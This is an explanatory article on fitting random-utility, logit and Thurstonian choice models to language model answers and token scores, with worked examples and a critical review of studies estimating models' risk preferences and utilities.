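# Fitting Random-Utility and Thurstonian Choice Models to Language Model Decisions

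## Choice probabilities, latent utilities and noise

Random-utility models are statistical models of choice that assign each option an unobserved value, add a random part to it, and assume that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Psychologists introduced the idea in the 1920s to measure judgements of such things as weight and handwriting, and economists later built on it to predict choices from the costs and other features of the alternatives. Researchers now fit the same models to the decisions of language models. They ask a language model the same question many times, or read the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, and use the responses or probabilities to estimate how much it values each option and how noisy its choices are.

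In an invented example, an agent built on a language model chooses from a menu of two options, doing a task or taking 60 points outright. A researcher asks a hundred times, and the agent takes the points 73 times. The share 0.73 estimates the choice probability of the points, which is the probability that the model picks that option from that menu under a stated prompt and decoding setting. A choice model converts this number into a difference in latent utility, the unobserved value of an option. The size of this difference depends on what the analyst assumes about the other 27 answers.

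### From token scores to an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, a model computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher number makes that token more likely to come next. Machine-learning papers call these numbers logits, but statisticians already used "logit" for a choice model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the terms overlap but refer to different things. Calling the numbers "token scores" avoids the confusion.

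Token scores can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user sets, then

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has only four candidate tokens:

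| Candidate token | Token score | P at T = 0.5 | P at T = 1 | P at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask to clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The columns use the same scores at different temperatures. As the temperature rises, probability spreads from the top token to the others.

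For any two tokens the denominator cancels, which leaves a simple expression for the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

ln(P(i)/P(j)) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T.

The token score for looking up the order is 1.15 higher than the score for escalating. At T = 1, the log-odds in favor of looking up the order are therefore 1.15, or odds of about 3.2 to 1. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds to 2.3 and raises the odds to about 10 to 1.

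A decoder, the routine that turns probabilities into text, then picks a token. In ordinary sampling, it divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a pseudo-random number and returns the token whose piece contains it. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time at that setting. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same weights, input and numerical conditions yield the same scores, and that the random draw comes afterwards. Commercial services rarely hold those conditions fixed, so the probabilities may shift slightly between calls.

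When the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", its choice probability is that token's softmax probability. If the model writes a paragraph before it answers, the decoder repeats the whole procedure for each token, adding the chosen token to the input for the next. The probability of a final answer is then the sum, over every text that leads to it, of the product of that text's token probabilities, so it does not correspond to any single token's score. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives the formula for this sum.

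### Utility plus noise

The random-utility model starts from the other end, with values instead of scores. Write the utility of option i as

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + eᵢ,

where Vᵢ is a fixed part and eᵢ is a random draw, new each time the question comes up. The chooser takes the option with the largest U. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, define the whole family in this way: the noise is independent across options and across choices, the analyst assumes its distribution, and the fixed parts are the unknowns. Each assumed distribution yields a different formula for the choice probabilities.

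The logit model assumes Gumbel noise, a bell-shaped distribution with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−exp(−t)). With two options, let d = V₁ − V₂. Option 1 wins whenever e₂ is smaller than e₁ + d. Suppose for a moment that e₁ equals t. Then option 1 wins with probability exp(−exp(−t)·exp(−d)). Averaging this over all values of t, each weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−t)·exp(−exp(−t)), and writing w for exp(−t), gives

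∫₀^∞ exp(−w·(1 + exp(−d))) dw = 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

This is the logistic curve. It passes through one half when the two fixed parts are equal and flattens towards 0 and 1 at the ends. If the noise has scale s instead of 1, d/s replaces d. More options add more terms inside the bracket, and the same integral then gives

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ/s) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/s).

The expression matches the softmax formula, with V in place of the token score and s in place of the temperature. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* includes a corollary that adding Gumbel noise of scale σ to every token score and taking the highest total produces each token with its softmax probability at temperature σ. Buchanan and Foster (2026) build an economic method on the same identity in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The identity holds even if the decoder adds no Gumbel noise. A decoder that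 picks a token by where one random number falls on an interval has the same choice probabilities as a chooser who adds Gumbel noise to utilities and takes the highest total, so the two cannot be distinguished by their answers, however many are collected. The identity does not settle whether token scores should be called utilities.

The probit model assumes normally distributed noise. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances, so

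P(1) = Φ((V₁ − V₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *A simple model of choice* (2019) works this out for two goods with fixed parts 3 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 1 on each. The formula gives Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, and a simulation with 10,000 draws per good gives 0.92 as well. With more than two options the normal distribution has no formula as compact as the logit's, which is much of the reason why the logit became the usual choice.

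### Thurstone's law and what followed

The probit for pairs is older than its name. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to explain why an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. His answer was that the reaction to a specimen fluctuates. Each specimen has a most common reaction, which fixes its place on the scale, and a spread around it, which he called the discriminal dispersion. For two specimens with scale values S₁ and S₂, dispersions σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation r between the fluctuations, the law reads

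S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂·√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

x₁₂ is the observed proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1, converted to a standard normal deviate, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. The correlation r reflects things that affect both reactions at once. It is positive when an observer in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, and negative when contrast with a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse.

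Thurstone called this general form Case I and saw that it can't be solved if every pair may have its own correlation, because each new proportion then adds a new unknown. If all pairs share one correlation r, he counted nine unknowns for five specimens (four scale values, four dispersions and r) and ten observed proportions, which makes five the minimum number of specimens. Case II applies the equation to a group of judges who each compare every pair once. Case III sets r to zero, so four specimens are enough. Case IV assumes that the dispersions differ only a little, which makes the equation linear.

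Case V, the version in widest use, makes all the dispersions equal and takes their common value as the unit:

S₁ − S₂ = √2·x₁₂.

Thurstone thought Case V fit for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. The two goods from the probit example show why. If the standard deviation of one good rises from 1 to 3 and nothing else changes, the better good wins with probability Φ(2/√10) = 0.74 instead of 0.92. An analyst who applies Case V to that proportion, with both standard deviations set to 1, obtains a gap of 0.89 when the true gap is 2. The estimated gap is smaller only because one good has become harder to judge. In a later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone offered a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V for a given set of data.

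Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct". He defined it as the spacing of the specimens that makes the reactions to each one normally distributed, so he was not claiming to have discovered that reactions follow a normal distribution. Part of this can be tested, because a spacing that works for one specimen must also work for its neighbours. But the scale values depend on the definition as much as on the observer, and so do the utilities that analysts now estimate with his equation.

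The models that researchers now fit developed from Thurstone's work in three steps. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Ernst Zermelo had anticipated in 1929, gives each option a positive strength and a probability of being chosen from a pair that is proportional to that strength. With strengths equal to exp(V/s), it is the binary logit. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to menus of any size and derived it from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. If the agent in the example chooses points over the task at 73 to 27 and a third option takes a fifth of the choices, then under Luce's rule the original pair would split about 58 to 22. Daniel McFadden, whose working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* dates from November 1972, tied the fixed part of utility to attributes of the options, such as their cost,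 so that an analyst can estimate what each attribute is worth. In Access Magazine, he credits Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak as his sources.

### What choices can identify

In both the logit and the probit, utilities enter only as a difference divided by a measure of noise. This creates two limits that more data does not remove.

Adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice probability, so the analyst has to fix an origin, usually by setting one option's utility to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. A fitted utility of −2 is therefore not evidence that a language model dislikes an option. An analyst can also put two sets of items on one scale only if at least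 one item appears in both.

Multiplying every utility and the noise scale by the same positive number doesn't change any choice probability either. Software packages fix the scale silently, and not all in the same way. Cattelan's running example is a survey of 303 Vienna students who compared six European universities in pairs. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model predicts that London wins with probability Φ(0.421) = 0.66. This matches the raw counts of 186 for London, 91 for Paris and 26 undecided if the undecided are split equally. The unit in this fit is the standard deviation of the difference between two options. Under Thurstone's Case V, with the dispersion of a single option as the unit, the gap for the same answers would be 0.60, which is equally correct.

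Some quantities do not depend on the unit. Suppose the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes. A change of unit multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the ratio of two weights stays put, and that ratio is an exchange rate: how much of one attribute makes up for a given loss of another. Buchanan and Foster rely on this. They ask language models to choose between investment portfolios and write the value of a portfolio as

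V = μ − βR,

where μ is its expected return, R is the variance plus the square of μ, and β measures aversion to risk. Sampled choices give one coefficient on the difference in return, κ/τ, and another on the difference in R, −κβ/τ, where τ is the sampling temperature and κ converts utility into units of token score. The choices alone reveal only the quotient κ/τ, although an experimenter who set τ can then work out κ. To obtain β one divides the second coefficient by the first and changes the sign, and both κ and τ drop out.

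Their sample question compares a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. With returns written as decimals, R is 0.0125 for the safer portfolio and 0.0544 for the riskier one. The two have equal value when β is 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.7. A chooser less risk-averse than this favours the riskier portfolio and a more risk-averse one favours the safer, however noisy their choices are.

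### The agent and the points

The invented agent can now have a complete choice curve. It may do the task or take x points outright, and it takes the points with probability

P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x − 50)/10)).

| Offer x | Log-odds of taking the points | P(x), logit | P(x), probit with standard deviation 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 40 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
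| 60 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 70 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The curve is described by its indifference point and its noise scale. The indifference point, the offer at which the agent chooses the two options equally often, is 50 points. The noise scale is 10 points, so each additional 10 points offered raises the log-odds of choosing the points by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A smaller noise scale would make the curve steeper around the same midpoint. At a noise scale of zero, the curve would become a step, and the agent would choose the task at every offer below 50 and the points at every offer above 50.

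A fitting program would report these numbers as an intercept of −5 and a slope of 0.1 per point, because the log-odds equal −5 + 0.1x. The indifference point is minus the intercept divided by the slope, and the noise scale is one over the slope. Suppose a second agent has coefficients twice as large, with an intercept of −10 and a slope of 0.2. It is also indifferent at 50 points. We can describe it as half as noisy, with a noise scale of 5 points, or as equally noisy but caring twice as much about both the task and the points. The choices fit both descriptions equally well. The noise scale has a definite value in points only because the analyst has taken one point as the unit of utility and assumed that each extra point adds as much utility as the last.

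The indifference point is the offer at which the choice curve crosses one half. It stays the same even if the value of points rises unevenly. Switching from logit to probit does not move it either, because in both models the difference between the two noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative.

The probit column uses normal noise with a standard deviation of 17 on the difference between the two utilities, and it stays within one percentage point of the logit at every offer. According to Vojnović and Yun, Gumbel noise of scale β has variance π²β²/6, so the logit's scale of 10 means a standard deviation of 12.8 on each option and 18.1 on the difference. The closest probit has a slightly smaller standard deviation, 17, because the logistic curve has heavier tails than the normal. If the noise is split equally between the task and the points, as in Case V, each has a standard deviation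 of 12. The equal split is also an assumption, because comparing a single task with a range of offers reveals only the total noise, which might come almost entirely from the task. Comparing the "noise" in two papers therefore requires checking which of these quantities each one reports.

The logit and probit models make noticeably different predictions only for extreme offers. At 10 points, the logit predicts that the agent accepts 1.8% of the time and the probit predicts 0.9%, or about 18 and 9 acceptances in a thousand answers. A slight tendency to pick the first option listed, or a few answers that name no option, could easily outweigh this difference.

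## The view that token scores are the model's utilities

The softmax formula gives the same choice probabilities as the logit model when token scores replace utilities and temperature replaces the noise scale. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the scores as the model's utilities. In a study of people, they argue, the analyst sees only choices and must assume a noise distribution to infer the utilities behind them. With a language model, the analyst can record the scores directly, and the only noise is a random draw whose rule and scale the experimenter sets.

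Reading the token scores gives a much more precise estimate than sampling answers. When the invented agent takes 60 points in 73 of 100 sampled answers, the estimated log-odds are 0.99 with a standard error of 0.23. At a temperature of 1, someone with access to the token scores would run the network once and read a gap of exactly 1.

This works only for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run the network and inspect its internal values. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models that often return only text. For those, Buchanan and Foster use sampled answers instead, but interpret the results in the same way.

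### The affine assumption

The match between the two formulas concerns tokens, and an economist wants to know about portfolios or tasks. To get from one to the other, Buchanan and Foster assume that the score of token i after prompt x is

zᵢ(x) = κVᵢ(x) + ζ(x).

V is the utility of the option that the token stands for, and κ is a positive number that converts utility into units of score. The last term, ζ(x), may differ between prompts but is the same for every token within a prompt, so subtracting one token's score from another's cancels it. κ has to be the same in every prompt. Otherwise, a score gap of 2 in one prompt and 1 in another would not mean that the first difference in utility is twice the second.

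The justification comes from expected-utility theory, which fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, so one can stretch the scale and move its origin without changing any preference. This allows the scores to be rescaled if they are utilities, but it gives no reason to think that the score of the letter "A" measures the value of portfolio A. The equation also has no term for anything else that could raise one letter's score above another's, such as how often the letter appears in ordinary text.

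### Two ways to estimate

Both estimators use the portfolio value V = μ − βR from the previous section, in which β measures risk aversion. For open-weight models the procedure is a regression:

1. Show the model a menu of two portfolios and record the scores of "A" and "B" at the point where the answer begins. If several tokens stand for the same letter, for instance with and without a leading space, add up their probabilities and convert the sum back into a score.
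2. Subtract the score of "B" from the score of "A".
3. Repeat with the two portfolios swapped and take half the difference between the two gaps, which removes any fixed bonus for a letter or a place in the list.
4. Regress the corrected gaps from all menus on the differences in return and in R, without an intercept:

Δz = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + η.

5. Read off κ = θ₁ and β = −θ₂/θ₁.

Temperature does not affect the scores, because the decoder divides by it only after the network has computed them. The residual η consists entirely of departures from the assumed utility function. In a survey it would also contain sampling error, but the same network returns the same scores for the same prompt.

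For closed models the researcher puts each menu to the model n times and counts the Y answers that pick "A". The predicted share is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(γ₁Δμ + γ₂ΔR))),

and the program searches for the values of γ₁ and γ₂ that make the observed counts most likely, by maximizing the sum over menus of

Y·ln p + (n − Y)·ln(1 − p).

The published estimates also include an intercept for an average tendency to answer "A". As before, β is −γ₂/γ₁ and κ is γ₁ times the temperature. Some menus provide much more information than others. The information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is indifferent and about 0.01 when it picks one option 99 times in 100. One answer from an indifferent model therefore provides about as much information as 25 answers to a menu where it nearly always picks the same option.

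### Twelve models and their portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five closed models in June 2026, all at temperature 1 and without reasoning before the answer. The prompt asked for a preferred "annual financial portfolio", listed two options by expected return and standard deviation, and ended with "I choose Option", so that the next token had to be a letter. Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which makes 170 possible portfolios. The open-weight models were given 680 estimation menus and the closed models 400, with 20 queries per menu, and every menu appeared in both orders. The estimation menus excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, because such a choice reveals nothing about the trade-off between return and risk.

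A separate set of menus tested whether the models choose as someone with a utility function would. The first requirement is monotonicity, which means that a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk than the other should get the higher probability. All twelve models satisfied this in every case. The requirement is easy to meet, since a network that had only learned the textbook rule that returns are good and risk is bad would also pass.

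All twelve also scored 1.000 on continuity. To test this, the researchers start with a portfolio that the model ranks below a reference portfolio, change it in small steps into one that the model ranks above the reference, and check that the log-odds change sign along the way. Because the endpoints are on opposite sides of the reference, any network whose scores change gradually will nearly always pass.

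Transitivity is a stricter test. If a model prefers a to b in one prompt and b to c in another, it should prefer a to c in a third. Random choices would meet this condition half the time, and eleven of the models met it in at least 95.7% of cases. Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest value, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

| Model | Scale κ | Risk aversion β | Transitivity |
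|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.957 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.968 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.857 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
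| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.987 |

Every estimate of β is positive, so every model is risk averse. The estimates range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral. If a portfolio with an expected return of 10% had its standard deviation raised from 20% to 30%, its expected return would have to rise to 11.6% to keep the fitted utility unchanged for Qwen 3 (8B), and to 18.4% for Ministral.

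The scale κ differs about fortyfold, and it has more influence on how often a model picks its preferred option. The estimates use percentages instead of decimals, so the break-even β of 1.7 for the previous section's sample question becomes 0.017. All twelve models are below that and should lean towards the riskier portfolio. With order effects removed, the fitted values imply that Gemma 4 picks this portfolio 99.95% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) picks it 53% of the time. Llama is about twice as risk averse, but that explains little of the difference, because with Gemma's β and its own κ it would still pick the riskier portfolio only 55% of the time.

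The scale κ is weak evidence about how much a model cares. If scores are utilities, Llama 3.1 (8B) cares about these portfolios a fortieth as much as Gemma 4 does. But training may equally have left Llama with flatter predictions for questions of this kind, which would imply the same κ.

### Installing a known utility

Buchanan and Foster also ran a check with a known answer by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen levels of risk aversion. For each training menu, they computed the score gap implied by the chosen utility, κ(Δμ − βΔR), and adjusted the weights to bring the model's actual gap closer to it. Additional terms in the training objective penalized shortcuts such as always favoring the first letter. They then estimated β on menus the model had not seen.

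For a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and for a target of 0.0045 it was 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence interval, but their reported standard errors are 0.000003 and 0.000017, which put the targets about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The misses are small in absolute terms, and a researcher who only wants to know whether a model is nearly risk neutral or clearly risk averse could ignore them. Buchanan and Foster also recovered the scale κ accurately, estimating 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991 for three versions trained with κ set to 1, 2 and 4.

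The regression therefore finds a utility function when fine-tuning has put one into the scores. The quality of the fit gives some indication of whether the original model also had one. The quadratic utility explains more than 99% of the variance in the score gaps in the fine-tuned models and 89% in the original Llama 3.1 (8B). Recorded scores have no sampling error, so the other 11% is variation that this utility function does not capture.

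### What the equivalence cannot show

The match between softmax and the logit model is algebraic, so it holds for any prompt and any network with a softmax at the end, even one with random weights. After "The capital of France is", a language model may score "Paris" 8 points above "Lyon". The logit model would treat this gap as a difference in utility, but it is no reason to conclude that the language model likes Paris better.

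Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to collect reward, has produced the same kind of result. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that a language model "can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function under some reward". A Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards, and "soft" means that the agent is also rewarded for keeping its behavior random. The proof defines the reward to fit the model's scores, so the result holds for every language model.

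A stronger version of this view depends on the training data. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that if the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations, the token scores are provably the optimal Q-function for the reward those experts were pursuing. This is the best theoretical support for reading value from scores, but the condition is demanding, since internet text has millions of authors with different aims. Even if the condition held, the reward would be for writing such text, and the score of "B" would measure how well "B" continues the page.

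Engineers who have tried to use log-probabilities as a reward have had to correct for factors other than quality that affect it. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" towards common, templated wording. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a short proof that such a reward can favor stopping early. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each further token can only lower the total, and a model that maximizes the total will end its answer as soon as ending is the most likely next step. Its remedy is to subtract the log-probability that a reference model gives to the same token. Buchanan and Foster avoid this length problem by allowing only single-letter answers, but it still affects comparisons between the probabilities of whole sentences.

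The wording of an answer also has a probability of its own. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) therefore rejects raw answer probability as a score and proposes to divide it by the probability of the same words after a neutral lead-in:

ln[P(answer | question) / P(answer | lead-in)].

Suppose the invented agent replies with the word "task" or "points", and that it completes a bare "I choose the" with "points" 62% of the time. The log-odds from wording alone are then about 0.5. Subtracting this from the agent's log-odds of −5 + 0.1x leaves −5.5 + 0.1x, which moves the indifference point from 50 points to 55. An analyst who treated the raw scores as utilities would undervalue the task by 5 points, and collecting more data would not correct the error.

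Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified individual neurons that do this in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters. "Token frequency neurons" raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. "Entropy neurons" make all the scores more or less spread out while barely changing their ranking. To test how entropy neurons work, the researchers fixed a neuron at its average value and measured the effect on the model's prediction error, with and without holding the network's final rescaling step constant. The two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, which means that much of the entropy neurons' effect comes through the rescaling.

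The two kinds of neuron affect different parts of the fitted curve. A frequency effect adds a constant to one option's score and moves the indifference point, as in the example with "points". If an entropy neuron halved every score gap in the agent's answers, the indifference point would stay at 50 and the noise scale would double from 10 points to 20. Stolfo and colleagues interpret entropy neurons as a hedge against confident predictions that could be wrong. If so, κ varies with how predictable the text is, which violates the affine assumption that κ is constant. The estimate of β is still valid as long as the rescaling is unrelated to the returns and risks on offer.

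The design of the portfolio experiment addresses part of the objection about frequency. The model answers with a letter, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds that models prefer some option letters to others. Swapping the portfolios cancels any constant preference for a letter, but not tendencies tied to the content, such as continuing a paragraph about investing with the conventional advice.

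There is also evidence that output scores measure value poorly, even in a network trained to judge it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six small models in two ways on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In one version, the reward for a response was the change in its log-probability relative to the starting model. In the other, an added linear layer computed the reward from the network's internal representation. When the test responses were paraphrased or translated, the log-probability version usually ranked them less accurately than the linear-layer version, which the paper attributes to its dependence on particular tokens. On new subjects, mathematics and code, the log-probability version did as well or better. Because the models judged whole responses rather than single letters, the result applies only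 partly to the portfolio task.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the log-probability version to recognize a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. It picked out the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but never produced one itself. Training had raised the probability of valid routes relative to the starting model, but that probability was still almost zero. The network's scores therefore contained a correct ranking that its raw output probabilities would not show.

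### Stability as the test

Buchanan and Foster anticipate the objection that their result is mere algebra. They write that their axioms are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture" but restrictions that they impose and then test. They concede that transitivity holds by construction within one prompt, because any list of numbers has an order. But agreement between prompts can fail, and the high transitivity figures come from separate prompts. Buchanan makes the same point in a blog post on the paper, where the first question is whether such agents have preferences "at all in a consistent sense".

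This is a good answer, and it moves the argument to the evidence on stability. An arbitrary set of scores would not yield the same β when the question changes in ways that should not matter. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation for the open-weight models with two other wordings of the prompt, one more compact and one with neutral synonyms:

| Model | β, main wording | β, compact wording | β, neutral synonyms |
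|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 behaves as the theory requires. Ministral is the most risk-averse of the twelve models under the main wording and about level with Gemma 4 under the other two. Llama 3.1 (8B) goes from strongly risk averse to almost risk neutral, a change of more than twenty times the standard error of the first estimate. The standard errors cover uncertainty within one wording but not the larger uncertainty between wordings. Part of the fourfold range in risk aversion therefore comes from the prompt, and the finding that all models are risk averse barely holds for Llama 3.1 (8B) under the compact wording. Monotonicity stayed perfect throughout, which confirms that it is a weak requirement.

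They also replaced the estimation menus with a random selection. β hardly changed, but κ rose by 7% to 47% in all seven open-weight models, so it depends on the choice of menus and is not a constant. One likely explanation is that the original selection favored menus with large differences, and score gaps grow less than in proportion to utility gaps. The share of variance explained fell from 89–98% to 48–71%. When four of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, β fell by almost half in Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in the other two. The single-token score is therefore not a reliable guide to what these models choose after reasoning.

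Other studies of model preferences are also divided. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), models divided money between themselves and others, and most preferred equal splits, more strongly than people usually do. The models tended to keep more when the social context was hidden. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested scored as risk neutral on a 13-item questionnaire under a plain prompt. This need not contradict a positive β, because the questionnaire has its own scoring bands, but it shows that one instrument can class a model as risk averse when another does not. The same models took more risk when the prompt had an aggressive tone and less when it was cautious. This shift is weaker evidence against stable utilities than the effect of synonyms, since a person told to be careful would also take less risk.

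By contrast, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that most models keep their relative positions across tasks as different as steering a drone and allocating care to patients. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) estimates the sure amount that a model treats as equal to a gamble, then varies the answer format, the order of the options and the way the sure amounts are presented. Larger model families gave consistently more stable results. The frontier models in that benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, are much newer than most of the twelve in the portfolio experiment, so the instability of an 8-billion-parameter Llama may be weak evidence about them. But these frontier models are closed and ran with their default reasoning, and they provide no single token score to read.

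## The view that utilities must be estimated from repeated answers

Repeated answers can be collected even from closed models and from models that reason before they answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a general procedure that uses repeated answers to estimate utilities. They asked language models to compare hundreds of short descriptions of the world and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers.

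The case for repeated answers is that judgements vary. A language model may choose differently when the options are reordered or when its answer is sampled again, and people also answer differently when a question is framed differently. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model values. Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a normal variable, as Thurstone did for handwriting specimens. The mean represents how much the model values the outcome, and the variance represents how much that valuation fluctuates.

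The method also needs no formula for value, because it gives each outcome its own number. Buchanan and Foster could write the value of a portfolio in terms of its return and risk, but no such formula covers both "You receive a kayak" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The claim that a model has utilities is testable, because no set of numbers will predict the choices of a respondent who flips coins. Mazeika and colleagues therefore take a good fit as evidence of coherent preferences, meaning that the model ranks every pair of outcomes or is indifferent between them, and that its rankings contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

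### From counts to a fitted probability

The researchers use a forced-choice prompt that describes two "observations about the state of the world", labeled Option A and Option B. They ask which implied state the model would prefer and instruct it to respond with only "A" or "B". For most experiments they run each prompt ten times at temperature 1, a setting that barely affected the estimated means in their checks. They then swap the two outcomes and repeat, for a total of 20 answers per pair. If a model always answers "A" in both orders, its answers average to an even split between the outcomes, which they interpret as indifference.

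Option order is the only part of the framing that varies in the main data, so the fitted variances reflect random sampling and option order, but not the effect of rewording the question.

The fitted model is Thurstone's Case III, which gives each outcome its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. It predicts that x is chosen over y with probability Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), the probit formula for a pair. A diagram in the later conference version by Mazeika and colleagues shows the parameters being updated until predicted and observed shares roughly match. The February 2025 paper does not specify which measure of mismatch the program minimizes. A standard choice is cross-entropy, which for each pair is the negative of the log-likelihood that Buchanan and Foster maximize, divided by the number of answers.

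The invented agent shows the arithmetic for one pair, the task against 60 points:

1. With the task listed first, the agent takes the points in 6 of 10 answers. With the points listed first, it takes them in 9 of 10. The observed share is 15/20, or 0.75.
2. Suppose the fit to all pairs gives the task a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 17, and gives 60 points a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2. The unit is one point, as before.
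3. The difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of √(17² + 2²), or 17.1.
4. The gap between the means is 10, which is 0.58 of these standard deviations.
5. The fitted probability is Φ(0.58), or 0.72.

The fitted value is 0.03 below the observed share, well within the standard error of about 0.10 for a share based on 20 answers. This pair adds 0.565 to the cross-entropy, compared with 0.562 if the prediction were exactly 0.75. Small misses like this one remain because each outcome has a single mean and variance, which must fit every pair in which it appears.

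### What a separate variance for each outcome adds

Suppose the researcher also asks the agent to choose between the task and 40 points, and between 40 points and 60 points. The agent is unsure about the task but always takes 60 points over 40. The table compares two fits, both with means of 40, 50 and 60. One gives every option a standard deviation of 12, and the other uses 17 for the task and 2 for each sum of points.

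| Pair | Observed share | Equal standard deviations | Separate standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points over the task | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The task over 40 points | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 60 points over 40 points | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

With equal standard deviations, the fitted agent takes 40 points over 60 about one time in eight. Moving the means does not solve the problem, because raising the predicted share for 60 over 40 to 0.99 would require placing the two sums about 40 units apart, which would also raise the predicted shares for the other two pairs to 0.88. Separate variances allow the fit to correctly attribute the noise to the task. They also help with real outcomes, since a language model may rank sums of money reliably but choose inconsistently when one option is a vague political event.

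This flexibility doubles the number of free parameters. With 500 outcomes there are 500 means and 500 variances, so fixing the origin and the unit leaves 998 free parameters, compared with 499 under Case V. The variances are also harder to estimate than the means, because an outcome's variance can be inferred only from how quickly its choice share changes as the outcomes it is compared with get better.

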